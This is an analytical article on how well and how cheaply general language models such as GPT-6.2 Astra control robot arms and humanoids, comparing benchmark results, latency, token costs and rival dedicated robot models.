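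GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt on Ember-0. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope change shape each time the robot touches them, so a single pull can make its plan outdated. The arms had no touch sensors and could not adjust their grip during the ten seconds or so that GPT-6.2 Astra still took, on average, to compute each set of movements. 量子位 writes that the model managed both tasks "easily" but gives no success rate for either, so the model could have succeeded in only one attempt in 30.

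OpenAI's developer account reposted the results, and Brockman publicly praised the model's work in robotics. XDOF expects that models will soon succeed on Ember-0 so often that the test can no longer distinguish between them. On RoboColosseum, another comparison on real robots, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place within a day in the ranking for the SO-101, the type of arm Simonian had used for the painting.

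A gain this broad may not appear in every task. In *ManipScope*, a simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra moved a cup onto a pad in four of five attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in one of five. The Wilson intervals (38% to 96% and 4% to 62%) overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. This is a good reason to compare the two models over hundreds of attempts rather than on a hand-picked task.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one rating, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 317 points above GPT-6 Astra. The difference in odds is therefore

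$$10^{317/400} \approx 6.2$$

so if the two models took the same robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have odds of about six to one of doing better.

Playground also asked whether better coding alone explained this, since these models often control a robot by writing code. Across 21 language models, those with higher coding scores usually had higher robot ratings. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, based on models released before October, and accounting for general intelligence as well reduces the gap only to 362. Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon made a much larger gain in coding over its predecessor than GPT-6.2 Astra did, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points.

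Playground suggests that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but concedes that public results can't yet establish the cause of the improvement. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI could have used its laboratory's large collection of robot recordings. More training with images and three-dimensional models could also explain the gain. OpenAI has not said what caused it, and the cause affects what GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence for. If the gain came from general training, it supports OpenAI's argument that robots need no special effort. If it came from robot data, OpenAI still needs its data collectors and roboticists, although they can contribute to a general-purpose model instead of a separate one.

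OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, four days after Fortune reported the end of the robotics team. The change in reporting lines was so recent that it is very unlikely to have contributed to the model. But OpenAI based its decision on a forecast that its next models would control robots better, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the first to appear afterwards, was better at controlling them.

Playground reports that the best language model still completely finishes only one in ten of the most difficult tasks in a physical version of RoboDojo. If the pace since September 2026 continued for another year, it would finish about nine in ten, but at the slower pace of the past two years it would finish about one in four. The faster forecast extends a trend of less than three months, so future progress is very uncertain.

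### A simulated humanoid with ten tasks

OpenAI is developing its own humanoid. Controlling a humanoid requires more of a model than controlling a pair of arms on a table, because the robot has to walk to the right place, look around and use its hands there.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control a physical robot arm in its laboratory. On November 25 it followed with AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which uses a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated test.

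The test measures what a model can learn from a little practice. For each of ten tasks it works like this:

1. The model controls the robot through five practice episodes, one after another, each in a new scene. It can write notes, programs and reusable skills as it goes.
2. The software keeps those files and discards everything else.
3. The model then faces ten scored episodes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Details of the task change too, such as the melody it has to play or the shelf it has to reach.
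4. Every scored episode starts afresh from a copy of the practice files, so a lesson from one cannot help in the next.

Complete success earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer. The final score is the average over the ten tasks.

| Model | Score | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 of 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 of 100 |

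GPT-6.2 Astra had 18 more successes than Fable 5.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied sharply by task. It succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. In every navigation episode, it and every other model tested walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks, which were making a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine.

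Almost every attempt at the last two tasks failed. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, five dishes ended up in the rack. No laundry episode ended with an item in the washing machine. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra had unfolded a T-shirt in the Ember-0 test, although the two tests differ in almost every other way. To load the washing machine, the humanoid has to reach it with its body in a workable position, gather loose cloth with three-fingered hands and get the cloth through the opening. Failure at any of these stages leaves the drum empty, so the final count does not show where an attempt failed.

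These models easily found their way and pressed the right keys, but had trouble with soft or awkward objects. This suggests that a household humanoid might become useful for other tasks before it can do chores such as laundry, which are a large part of what people would want from the personal robot that Altman has set as a long-term aim.

### Physical humanoids

Researchers have also connected Astra to real G1 robots, but other software controlled the walking. One example is *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), a system that gives a model a lasting map of its surroundings. The robot carried a laser scanner on its head and depth cameras on its body, and the software used their readings to draw an overhead map of the room.

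Astra chose a destination by pointing to a place on the map. A conventional route planner, A*, then found a path that avoided collisions, and a path follower turned it into walking speeds for the robot's built-in controller. Starting in a corridor, the robot had to find a bed, go to an area with fruit and vegetables, and return to the same bed. It completed the journey even though the researchers switched off some of the lights before the return trip, which made the bed look somewhat different.

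The test covered one route on one robot, so the system's reliability is unknown. The return trip is the most interesting part because the robot reused what it had stored on its first visit. Astra did not have to keep its balance or coordinate 29 joints, and the robot handled no objects.

HomeBody goes further with a physical G1, having it tidy a kitchen. Astra decides what to do next and calls skills from a library, which supplies the movements, so Astra doesn't have to move the whole body joint by joint or place the fingers itself. This is closer to SayCan than to the painting, and the tidy kitchen is therefore as much evidence of how well the skills work as of what Astra can do.

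## How slow and how costly control by a large model is

In Nvidia's Astranomy study, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision under direct control, according to Huxiu. A block on a table stays put in that time, but a dropped cup falls 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second. A part on a conveyor moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 3.7 metres during the delay, so a command based on the old camera image would send the gripper to an empty spot.

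Chen Boyuan, a Chinese AI founder quoted by Huxiu, points out that a delay of 100 milliseconds is unnoticeable in a chat window but can amount to three control cycles on a real robot. Chen also tested Astra with a gripper and found that it could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup.

### Controller frequency and decision rate

A fast controller cannot make up for slow decisions. In the humanoid tests in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the whole-body controllers ran 50 times a second and the joint control 500 times a second, however long Astra took to choose the next target. If one decision covers $n$ control steps and the controller runs $f$ steps a second, the robot can move without stopping only if

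$$\frac{n}{f} \ge L$$

where $L$ is the wait for the next decision. With the 0.8-second movements of the improved RoboDojo harness and a wait of 18.56 seconds, an arm would be moving about 4% of the time. This fits an industry source's remark to Huxiu that most online videos of Astra controlling robots have to run at 16 or even 32 times normal speed to be watchable.

The Galbot Team's obstacle course is the extreme case. For 30 seconds of humanoid movement, the software called Astra 250 times, at an average of 39.86 seconds a call:

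$$250 \times 39.86\ \text{s} = 9{,}965\ \text{s} \approx 2\ \text{h}\ 46\ \text{min}$$

The simulator paused its physics while Astra responded. Each call produced 0.12 seconds of movement, so Astra would have had to respond about 330 times faster to keep up with a real robot. The dedicated motion generator needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

Waits were shorter in other tests, but still too long for continuous movement. The contact figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), and the averages for picking up objects and aligning blocks are calculated from the totals in *RoboICL* (2026).

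| Task | Wait per call to Astra |
|---|---|
| Contact tasks, cameras and touch | 14.0 s (median) |
| Contact tasks, cameras only | 15.4 s (median) |
| RoboLab-120, direct action generation | 18.56 s (mean) |
| Picking up objects | 36 s (mean) |
| Humanoid obstacle course | 39.86 s (mean) |
| Aligning blocks | 52 s (mean) |

In the contact tests, one response in ten took longer than about 45 seconds, including any time spent queued at the provider. If delays are independent, a task with ten calls to the model has a 65% chance of at least one wait that long, so a robot has to be able to cope with slow responses.

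A model's response time also leaves out part of the delay. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures the time from the end of the latest observation to the start of the robot's next action, including any calculations in between. This is a better measure for robotics because it gives the age of the information the robot acts on.

Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, said on a podcast that Astra's internal reasoning is very long and takes roughly as much time for simple tasks as for complex ones. GPT-6.2 Astra may be quicker. It took about ten seconds per set of movements on the Ember-0 benchmark, but the tasks and software were different, so this figure is only roughly comparable with those in the table.

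Over a whole task, the gap in speed with dedicated models is narrower but still large. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra took 7.82 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as starVLA, a family of dedicated models. On RoboDojo it took 28.43 minutes, more than ten times as long. They caution that the evaluation settings differed. On real robots, repeated attempts and corrections could stretch a task to about 20 minutes.

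### What the tokens cost

Providers charge for using a model by the token, a small piece of text or image data. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) gives Astra's September list prices as $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens, which the provider has processed in an earlier call.

Cached tokens dominate robot control because a harness often sends the whole record of the attempt again at every turn. If each turn adds $c$ tokens to the record, $n$ turns send

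$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper, but their number still grows this way.

In 50 RoboDojo attempts, direct control used 1.132 billion tokens, or 22.6 million per attempt, and hybrid control used 12.5 million per attempt. The Galbot Team divide these totals into cached input, new input and output, so it is possible to estimate the bill. For direct control, in millions of tokens,

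$$\frac{1107.3 \times \$1 + 22.91 \times \$10 + 2.09 \times \$50}{50} \approx \$29\ \text{per attempt}$$

The same calculation gives about $17 for hybrid control. The provider's surcharge for storing new input in the cache would raise both figures slightly. Hybrid control also succeeded more often, so the gap per completed task is wider, at about $35 for hybrid control against $111.

Published costs from other tests cover a wide range:

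| Test | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, direct action generation, per task | about 0.16 million | $1.96 |
| Toloka's physical two-armed robot, per attempt | not given | about $5 |
| Nvidia, Astra supervising a policy, per attempt | about 11 million | $17.72 |
| RoboLab-120, agent run in Codex, per success | 30.9 million | $36.40 |
| Putting a pen in a holder | not given | $55 |
| Hardest tasks on a physical RoboDojo, per success | not given | about $115 |

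The two RoboLab-120 figures come from *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026), a column on the Chinese portal Sina. The agent run cost 19 times as much as direct action generation, far less than its token count would suggest, presumably because most of its tokens were cached. Each additional success still cost roughly $300. For most jobs, it would be better to use direct action generation and retry if it fails, provided that a failed attempt breaks nothing.

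The pen task took more than four hours, according to Huxiu, which attributes the result to the study by SenseTime and its partners. A person would need a few seconds. The study's report, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, estimates cost at roughly $1 per million tokens, since about 98% of the tokens in its runs were cached.

Playground's figure of $115 per completed task is for the best language model in November 2026, which completed one in ten of the hardest tasks and took about 30 minutes per success. Both figures seem to include failed attempts. If so, a single attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. Playground's faster forecast for late 2027 is about $12 and three minutes per completed task, which would then assume that models fail less often, not that calls become cheaper or faster.

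This would still be slow for a factory. Huxiu cites a 37-second cycle for loading parts on a BMW production line. Two of Astra's decisions in the Nvidia study would take 37.12 seconds, not counting the time the robot needs to move. An eight-hour shift has about 780 such cycles, so even at $1.96 each the model would cost about $1,500 a shift. A home robot could tidy up while its owner is out, so 20 minutes for one object might be tolerable, but $29 would be too expensive for an attempt that may fail.

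### When the connection fails

Astra runs in a data centre, so the robot depends on a network. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, considers the round-trip delay, the bandwidth and the risk of losing the connection unacceptable in industrial settings. The delay is currently the smallest of these problems, because a round trip normally takes a small fraction of a second, while Astra takes many seconds to respond. Both the delay and the bandwidth needed to send images would matter more for a model that answered several times a second.

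Losing the connection is serious at any speed. A robot arm above a table can usually stop and hold its position, which requires only the local controller. Stopping is not enough if the arm is pouring water, because the water keeps flowing. For a standing humanoid, freezing the joints can itself cause a fall. If the robot behaves like a weight on a stiff pole of height $h$, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows as

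$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{h/g}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 0.7 metres up, a lean of one degree becomes about 20 degrees in one second. Balance therefore has to run on the robot, along with enough software to put down a load or step away from a person.

O'Shei argues that these control loops and safety rules must work with or without a network, but accepts that the cloud may suit high-level planning. This argument is a strong objection to a robot that carries only motors and a radio. It does not rule out Astra choosing targets remotely, as long as the robot can reach a safe state on its own.

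### Fewer calls to the model

The simplest remedy is to get more movement from each call. In the SenseTime tests, having Astra review a policy's actions four at a time instead of one at a time cut token use by almost two-thirds without lowering the success rate. But the robot cannot react to anything new until a sequence ends, and on RoboDojo Astra scored better when the harness cut movements short. Longer sequences would also have left the humanoid slow on the obstacle course. Each of Astra's plans covered half a second, and using each plan in full would have reduced the 250 calls to 60, but the robot would still have waited 40 minutes for 30 seconds of movement.

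*RoboICL* tested a gate, called Jev, that determined whether the robot could reuse planned steps instead of calling Astra again. Over five attempts at picking up objects, the gate reduced calls from 116 to 60 and time spent waiting for Astra from 4,192 to 2,095 seconds, while successes rose from four to five. On aligning blocks, waiting time fell by more than half, but successes fell from three to two. These samples are too small to show an effect on reliability. Even with the gate, the four pickups that succeeded under both conditions took almost ten minutes each.

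In hybrid control, a dedicated policy handles most of the movement, but Astra still has to review the policy's proposals, which limits the savings. Hybrid control used 45% fewer tokens than direct control on RoboDojo. On RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, however, it made more requests to the model, with a median of 108 per attempt compared with 85 for direct control.

Writing code has better evidence behind it. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* compared an agent that writes programs with one that calls tools step by step, both using Astra, and found that the programs needed 65% fewer tokens. The saving depended on the task:

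| Benchmark | Cost of tool calling relative to code |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro | 2.5 times |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 1.6 times |
| RoboCasa, multi-step tasks | 1.4 times |
| RoboCasa, single-step tasks | 1.0 times |

A loop in a program can replace many separate tool calls, but a short task has few calls to replace. Code solved 96 cases that tool calling did not, and tool calling solved 36 that code did not. In 52 of the 96, tool calling had reached its call limit, so part of code's advantage comes from that limit. The study counted calls and tokens but did not time the attempts, because delays on its shared connection varied too much. It therefore shows that code is cheaper. Code is probably also faster, but the study does not prove it.

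In that comparison, Astra was still writing code during the task. ASPIRE finishes the program beforehand, which also spreads the development cost over every run. A program that cost $1,000 to write and ran 100,000 times would add one cent per run. Finishing the program in advance is the most convincing remedy for a factory, although the perception software would have to run locally too.

### Faster and smaller models

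OpenAI can also speed up the model itself. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a version that generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one. If Nvidia's 18.56-second delay came entirely from generating tokens, this version could cut it to 2.3 seconds. The actual reduction would be smaller because queues and image processing also take time. Harris discusses the version's benefits for coding agents and interactive applications, so its benefit for robots remains an estimate.

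Lowering the reasoning effort also shortens the delay. In general tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra took 3.30 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest reasoning effort and 267.02 seconds at the highest. Astra scored a few points lower on RoboDojo at low effort, a loss that could be acceptable for many slow tasks, but three seconds is still too long to catch a slipping glass.

The usual proposal for reactions of that kind is a small model on the robot. 数码选购课 suggests that local models could handle routine movements while the large one plans and deals with exceptions, and that engineers could compress or distil the large model for robots, but it offers no measurements. *AI Breakthrough Tracker* reports one result for PRISM, a related method that trains small language models to imitate a larger one. The small models reached 93% of GPT-4o's performance at robot planning while running entirely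 on the device. However, GPT-4o is much less capable than Astra, and planning tolerates delay better than the rest of the job does.

A small model that reproduced Astra's movements many times a second would need training on examples of robot control, probably from Astra's successful attempts. OpenAI would then have a dedicated robot model again, one that learned from Astra instead of from a human operator or Sora.

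## The case for and against dedicated robot models

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a robot needs a model that can interpret instructions and a fast controller near its motors. They disagree about what should turn an instruction such as "plug in the cable" into hand movements for the controller to carry out. OpenAI expects its general-purpose models to do this, while Google, Nvidia and the robot maker Unitree still train models for it on robot data.

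### What broad training gives a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model that handles a green cup may fail with a red one, according to Huxiu. A general-purpose model has trained on pictures and descriptions of many cups, so nobody has to record a new demonstration for each colour.

In a harder test, Xu Huazhe's group at Tsinghua University split the lower end of a flower stem in two so that it would not fit easily into a vase. Astra pinched the halves together and pushed the stem in. Xu credits Astra's grasp of three-dimensional space and thinks it is already good enough to help with many tasks in which nothing moves on its own. This is an anecdote without a success rate, but it is consistent with Astra's large lead over dedicated policies on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks.

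Some researchers expect general models to replace dedicated robot models entirely. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Shi similarly interprets OpenAI's decision as a sign that robotics is no longer a special problem.

The other advantage of general models is that they improve quickly. In November, Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. 凤凰网 reports an average success rate of 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra in the same test framework. Fable 5.1 was already available in September, so Anthropic more than doubled its result in about two months. A robot company would have to pay for such an improvement itself, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can spread the cost over customers who use their models for code and documents.

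People who compete with the general models take the threat seriously. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the world-model company GigaAI, said in September that language-model companies may well swallow the robot-AI companies, which have perhaps one or two years left. Shen Yujun, chief scientist of Ant Group's robotics company, compared the situation to that of firms that specialized in customizing language models a few years ago. Much of their work became pointless when the underlying models suddenly went, as Shen put it, from a score of 60 to 90. Neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat to their own business.

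The argument is weaker if some of this improvement came from training on robot data, as Playground suspects, rather than from broad training alone.

### Wang Xingxing's forecast for GPT-7

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid, said at an industrial fair in Shanghai on October 12 that GPT-7 might "break straight through" the problem of embodied intelligence if it comes out next year. In *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, 胡 (2026) also quotes Wang as saying that the biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough.

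Wang had evidence from Unitree, which had connected GPT-6 to various robots of its own and got better results than expected. On October 22 Wang showed a robot copying a picture with a brush, changing colours and rinsing the brush between them. According to 凤凰网, Unitree had neither trained the model for the task nor written a complicated program of movements.

Wang extrapolates from the pace of AI progress, arguing that models improve noticeably every month or two, so another large step could bring the turning point within one or two years. Earlier in 2026, Wang defined that turning point as the point when a robot can complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, according to 新浪网's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026). This standard makes the forecast easy to check. Dedicated models still fall short of it, judging by Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41% of the physical tasks on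 Ember-0, without the added difficulty of a new home each time.

The headline also omits Wang's reservations. At the same fair, Wang said that robots still had trouble with generalization and efficiency, and that data from real robots remained crucial for the last few centimetres of a task. On November 5, Wang said that the best general models plan well but that fitting parts together often fails in the last few millimetres. Unitree still trains its own robot model. It also sells robot bodies, which would become more valuable if customers could buy a capable model from another supplier to run them.

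The forecast is therefore more plausible for tidying a room than for assembling a gearbox. OpenAI has not released GPT-7, so for now the forecast is based on the speed of recent progress.

### Tedrake and the factory floor

According to O'Shei, MIT robotics professor Russ Tedrake defends the robot companies by arguing that those operating on factory floors gather physical data about particular sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. Such data might include the force at which a plastic clip breaks, or the way parts settle in a half-empty bin. Hardly anyone writes these things down or films them for the internet, and OpenAI's recordings of toast and laundry would not supply them either.

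Others describe the same shortage of data. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, said at the Shanghai fair that each manufacturer keeps its industrial data locked in a "drawer", and asked companies such as Haier and Schneider to share theirs with robot makers. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders of Dexory, a warehouse robot maker, say, rhetorically, that AI for the physical world is "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because it lacks data.

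Tedrake also runs a business that depends on this argument. 凤凰网's *成立半年融资3亿美元，这家工业通用机器人公司成新晋独角兽* (2026) identifies him as co-founder and chief executive of Walden Robotics, which separated from the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026. Popa's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs* (2026) reports that the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Walden's wheeled robots began working at a Toyota plant in North America in February.

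The plant is also Tedrake's best evidence. Stevens (2026) reports in *Data centers to factory floors* that Walden's robots have worked full production shifts alongside people since May, loading machines, sorting parts into kits and preparing sub-assemblies. Walden designs them to keep learning on the job and to ask a person for help when they need it. Months of shifts are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but they do not show how often somebody had to step in.

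Long service matters because many faults are rare. Suppose that one part in 5,000 arrives bent. If a robot handles $n$ parts, the chance that its data include at least one bent part is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^n$$

If one part in 5,000 is unusual, five recorded demonstrations would include an unusual part about 0.1% of the time. A robot that handles 780 parts a shift would handle about 39 unusual ones in 250 shifts, which is enough to learn from.

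Tedrake is right that this data is valuable, but a factory could give its recordings to a general-purpose model instead of using a dedicated one. Astra improved considerably on RoboDojo after compiling notes from demonstrations, with no change to its weights, and a developer could also train a general model further on factory data. The owner of the data would still be in a strong position, because OpenAI would have to bargain for access. Tedrake's point is therefore a stronger argument about who will control the business than about which kind of model will run the robot.

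Tedrake has said that the field can start from video and multimodal models that already contain knowledge of the world, then train them to output actions, rather than have robots learn everything from scratch.

### Quick reactions and the last few millimetres

Another argument for dedicated models is based on the skills robots need rather than on data. Hansen and Xu of Google write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that robots need accurate spatial reasoning and must also time their decisions to the speed of the physical world. Chen Boyuan, in whose test Astra took up to an hour to pick up a cup, concludes that physical AI needs its own foundation models.

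Dedicated training has produced good results on the kind of task Astra struggles with. Nvidia had real robots practise by trial and error, after which they plugged in cables in 94% of attempts and chargers in 96%, according to 凤凰网. Astra fitted a puzzle piece into its recess in two of 20 attempts. The tasks differ, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Fingers remain difficult even with dedicated training. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for Google's July model on two kinds of hardware:

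| Hardware | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Two arms with grippers | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Screwing in a bulb | 36% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |

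A model that unscrews a bulb nine times out of ten but usually cannot screw one in is not yet reliable. Some of Astra's failures with hands must therefore come from the difficulty of contact itself, and a company cannot assume that training on robot data will remove that difficulty.

### Planner, supervisor or research assistant

Many roboticists would rather combine dedicated and general models. Chen Zhe, founding partner of the investment firm Alphaist, divides the uses of Astra into controlling a robot directly, correcting a VLA, and doing research, such as building simulations and tuning policies. In the second use, a dedicated policy still moves the robot, and the third can help create one.

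Wang Yunbo, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, distinguishes a robot's "slow brain", which understands and plans, from the rest of the system. Wang thinks the slow brain should now be based on a large language model, because VLAs trained only on demonstrations are no longer the best choice for it. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything", because it reacts slowly and depends on a connection.

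The tests of hybrid control support this position well on familiar tasks that require dexterity, but the policy added nothing on unfamiliar one-armed tasks. The combination will last only if the policy keeps contributing as the general model improves, and the existing tests cannot show whether it will.

Using Astra for research could keep dedicated models in use for longer. Wang Jiawei, chief scientist of the Chinese robotics company 深朴智能, had Astra label and clean robot recordings. Astra did this better than people at about the same cost, and could work around the clock. Huxiu cites an Nvidia estimate that labelling an hour of robot video with Astra at its highest reasoning effort costs about $88.50. At that price, labelling the 2,500 hours of robot data used for Unitree's latest model would cost about $221,000. A small company could afford that, so better general models could lead to more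 dedicated ones.

An informal poll suggests that this pragmatic view, which treats large models as a tool, is the most common. Chen Zhe told Huxiu that somebody had questioned more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference held in Pittsburgh in late September and early October. About a third reportedly said robotics research was over, but the pragmatists outnumbered them.

The poll deserves little weight. Huxiu got the result second-hand from an investor, without the name of the pollster, the wording of the question or the way the researchers were chosen. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. "Over" is also ambiguous, since a researcher might mean that Astra had solved the problem or that university laboratories could no longer compete. The poll took place only weeks after Astra's release, before most of the detailed tests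 had appeared.

### What the rivals built in 2026

Google has gone furthest in using both kinds of model. In July it released Gemini Robotics 2, which extends control to a humanoid's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, three days before Fortune reported OpenAI's reorganization. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the new model as Google's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model.

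Google tested its new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in Mercedes-Benz factories in Germany and Hungary. An Apollo 2 humanoid from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow. The two models succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google also used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to help build simulations and analyse failures.

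Nvidia's GR00T 2, also released in November, is a world action model. It takes in recent video $o_{\le t}$, the robot's state $s_t$ and an instruction $\ell$, and predicts the coming images and movements together:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+k},\ a_{t:t+k-1} \mid o_{\le t},\ s_t,\ \ell)$$

The robot carries out the predicted movements, and the model starts again with new video. Nvidia built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, its family of models that simulate the physical world. OpenAI had planned to do something similar with Sora, so GR00T 2 is some of the best public evidence on whether the plan OpenAI abandoned could have worked.

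*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 had an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data per task, and adapting the model to them takes about half an hour on one graphics card. Without any demonstrations, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) gives 40% as its average success rate without demonstrations. These figures could both be right, since a task counts as completed even if the robot succeeds only once in ten attempts, but one figure may be a misreading of the other.

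GR00T 2 strengthens the case for dedicated models because it can be adapted with three minutes of data. It also weakens part of Tedrake's argument, because a newcomer can record that much in an afternoon. But a newcomer would need longer to gain experience with rare problems, such as a bent part that turns up once in 5,000.

Unitree's UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 has 6 billion parameters and covers 64 tasks, from folding towels to making a bed. 凤凰网's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning component scored 82.0 on Where2Place, a test of spatial understanding, against 69.0 for GPT-6 Astra. So a small model can beat Astra at a narrow skill that robots need, though pointing to where an object should go is easier than putting it there.

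Physical Intelligence and Figure disagree about another kind of specialization, whether a model should be tied to one robot. Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* contrasts Figure, which designs its model around its own robot, with Physical Intelligence, which sells one model for many kinds of robot. Figure plans to support its approach with up to 100,000 graphics processors. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has become small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer, which Astra cannot do. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60% and raised its score on one benchmark from 20.5% to 30.8%.

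These companies' models are less separate from general ones than the word "dedicated" suggests:

| Dedicated model | What its makers started from | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini Robotics | Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model | Physical movement as a new kind of output |
| GR00T 2 | Cosmos, a world model | Robot data and human data, including 100,000 hours of first-person video |
| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model | Over 5 million reasoning examples and about 2,500 hours of robot data |
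| Helix | An open-weight vision-language model | About 500 hours of teleoperation |

The first row comes from Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*. In every row, the developers started with a model that had broad knowledge and trained it to move a robot. If OpenAI trains GPT-7 on its laboratory's recordings, it will do much the same, except that the resulting model will also write code and answer questions. So the disagreement is about whether robot training should produce a separate model, and how small that model needs to be.

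### From benchmark wins to useful work

Supporters of general models infer from Astra's benchmark results that its successors will do useful work. That is a large inference, because a robot must be far more reliable in a workplace than on a benchmark. At BMW's pace of about 780 cycles a shift, Google's 96% success rate would mean about 31 failures per shift. To fail only once a shift, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.87%.

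Google has not disclosed the number of trials or the cycle time, so its dedicated model has not passed this test either. A 96% success rate may still be useful if a worker only has to pick up a bracket after each failure, but it would be unacceptable if each failure stopped the line.

Jia Peng, a co-founder of the robotics company 至简动力, accepts that Astra has a general understanding of space but is waiting for a "Claude Code moment", when a model becomes productive at physical work the way Anthropic's coding tool did at programming. Jia expects this to take three to five years. That estimate is no better founded than Wang Xingxing's, but productivity is the right standard. A robot has to save more labour than its supervision and repairs require, and success rates in simulation don't measure this.

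The inference from benchmarks to usefulness is more reasonable for a household robot, which has to handle unfamiliar tasks, than for a production line.

### From slow today to slow for ever

The opposing argument is that robots will always need a dedicated model because Astra is slow. Astra would have to run about 150 times faster than it did in Nvidia's study to match the larger part of Figure's Helix. OpenAI's Ultrafast version would still be about 19 times too slow at best.

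A factor of 19 is large, but shorter reasoning, better chips and smaller models could all reduce it, and no law of physics prevents that. Treating Astra's present delay as a permanent limit repeats the mistake of assuming in 2025 that language models would only ever plan. Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robot-hand company Sharpa, expects robots to do their "thinking" in the cloud in the near term because onboard computers are too weak, but to do more of it onboard if they reach ordinary homes in ten years or so.

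A dedicated model that only has to move a robot's hand can be smaller than a general model that can also draft a contract. On the same chip, the smaller model can respond sooner and use less power, and it will keep that advantage however fast the hardware becomes. The faster response matters as long as the general model is too slow for the task. Once a general model can choose a new target several times a second, the extra speed will hardly matter for putting brackets in a container, but it could still help a robot catch a slipping glass.

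## Robot hardware in Greg Brockman's Applied organization

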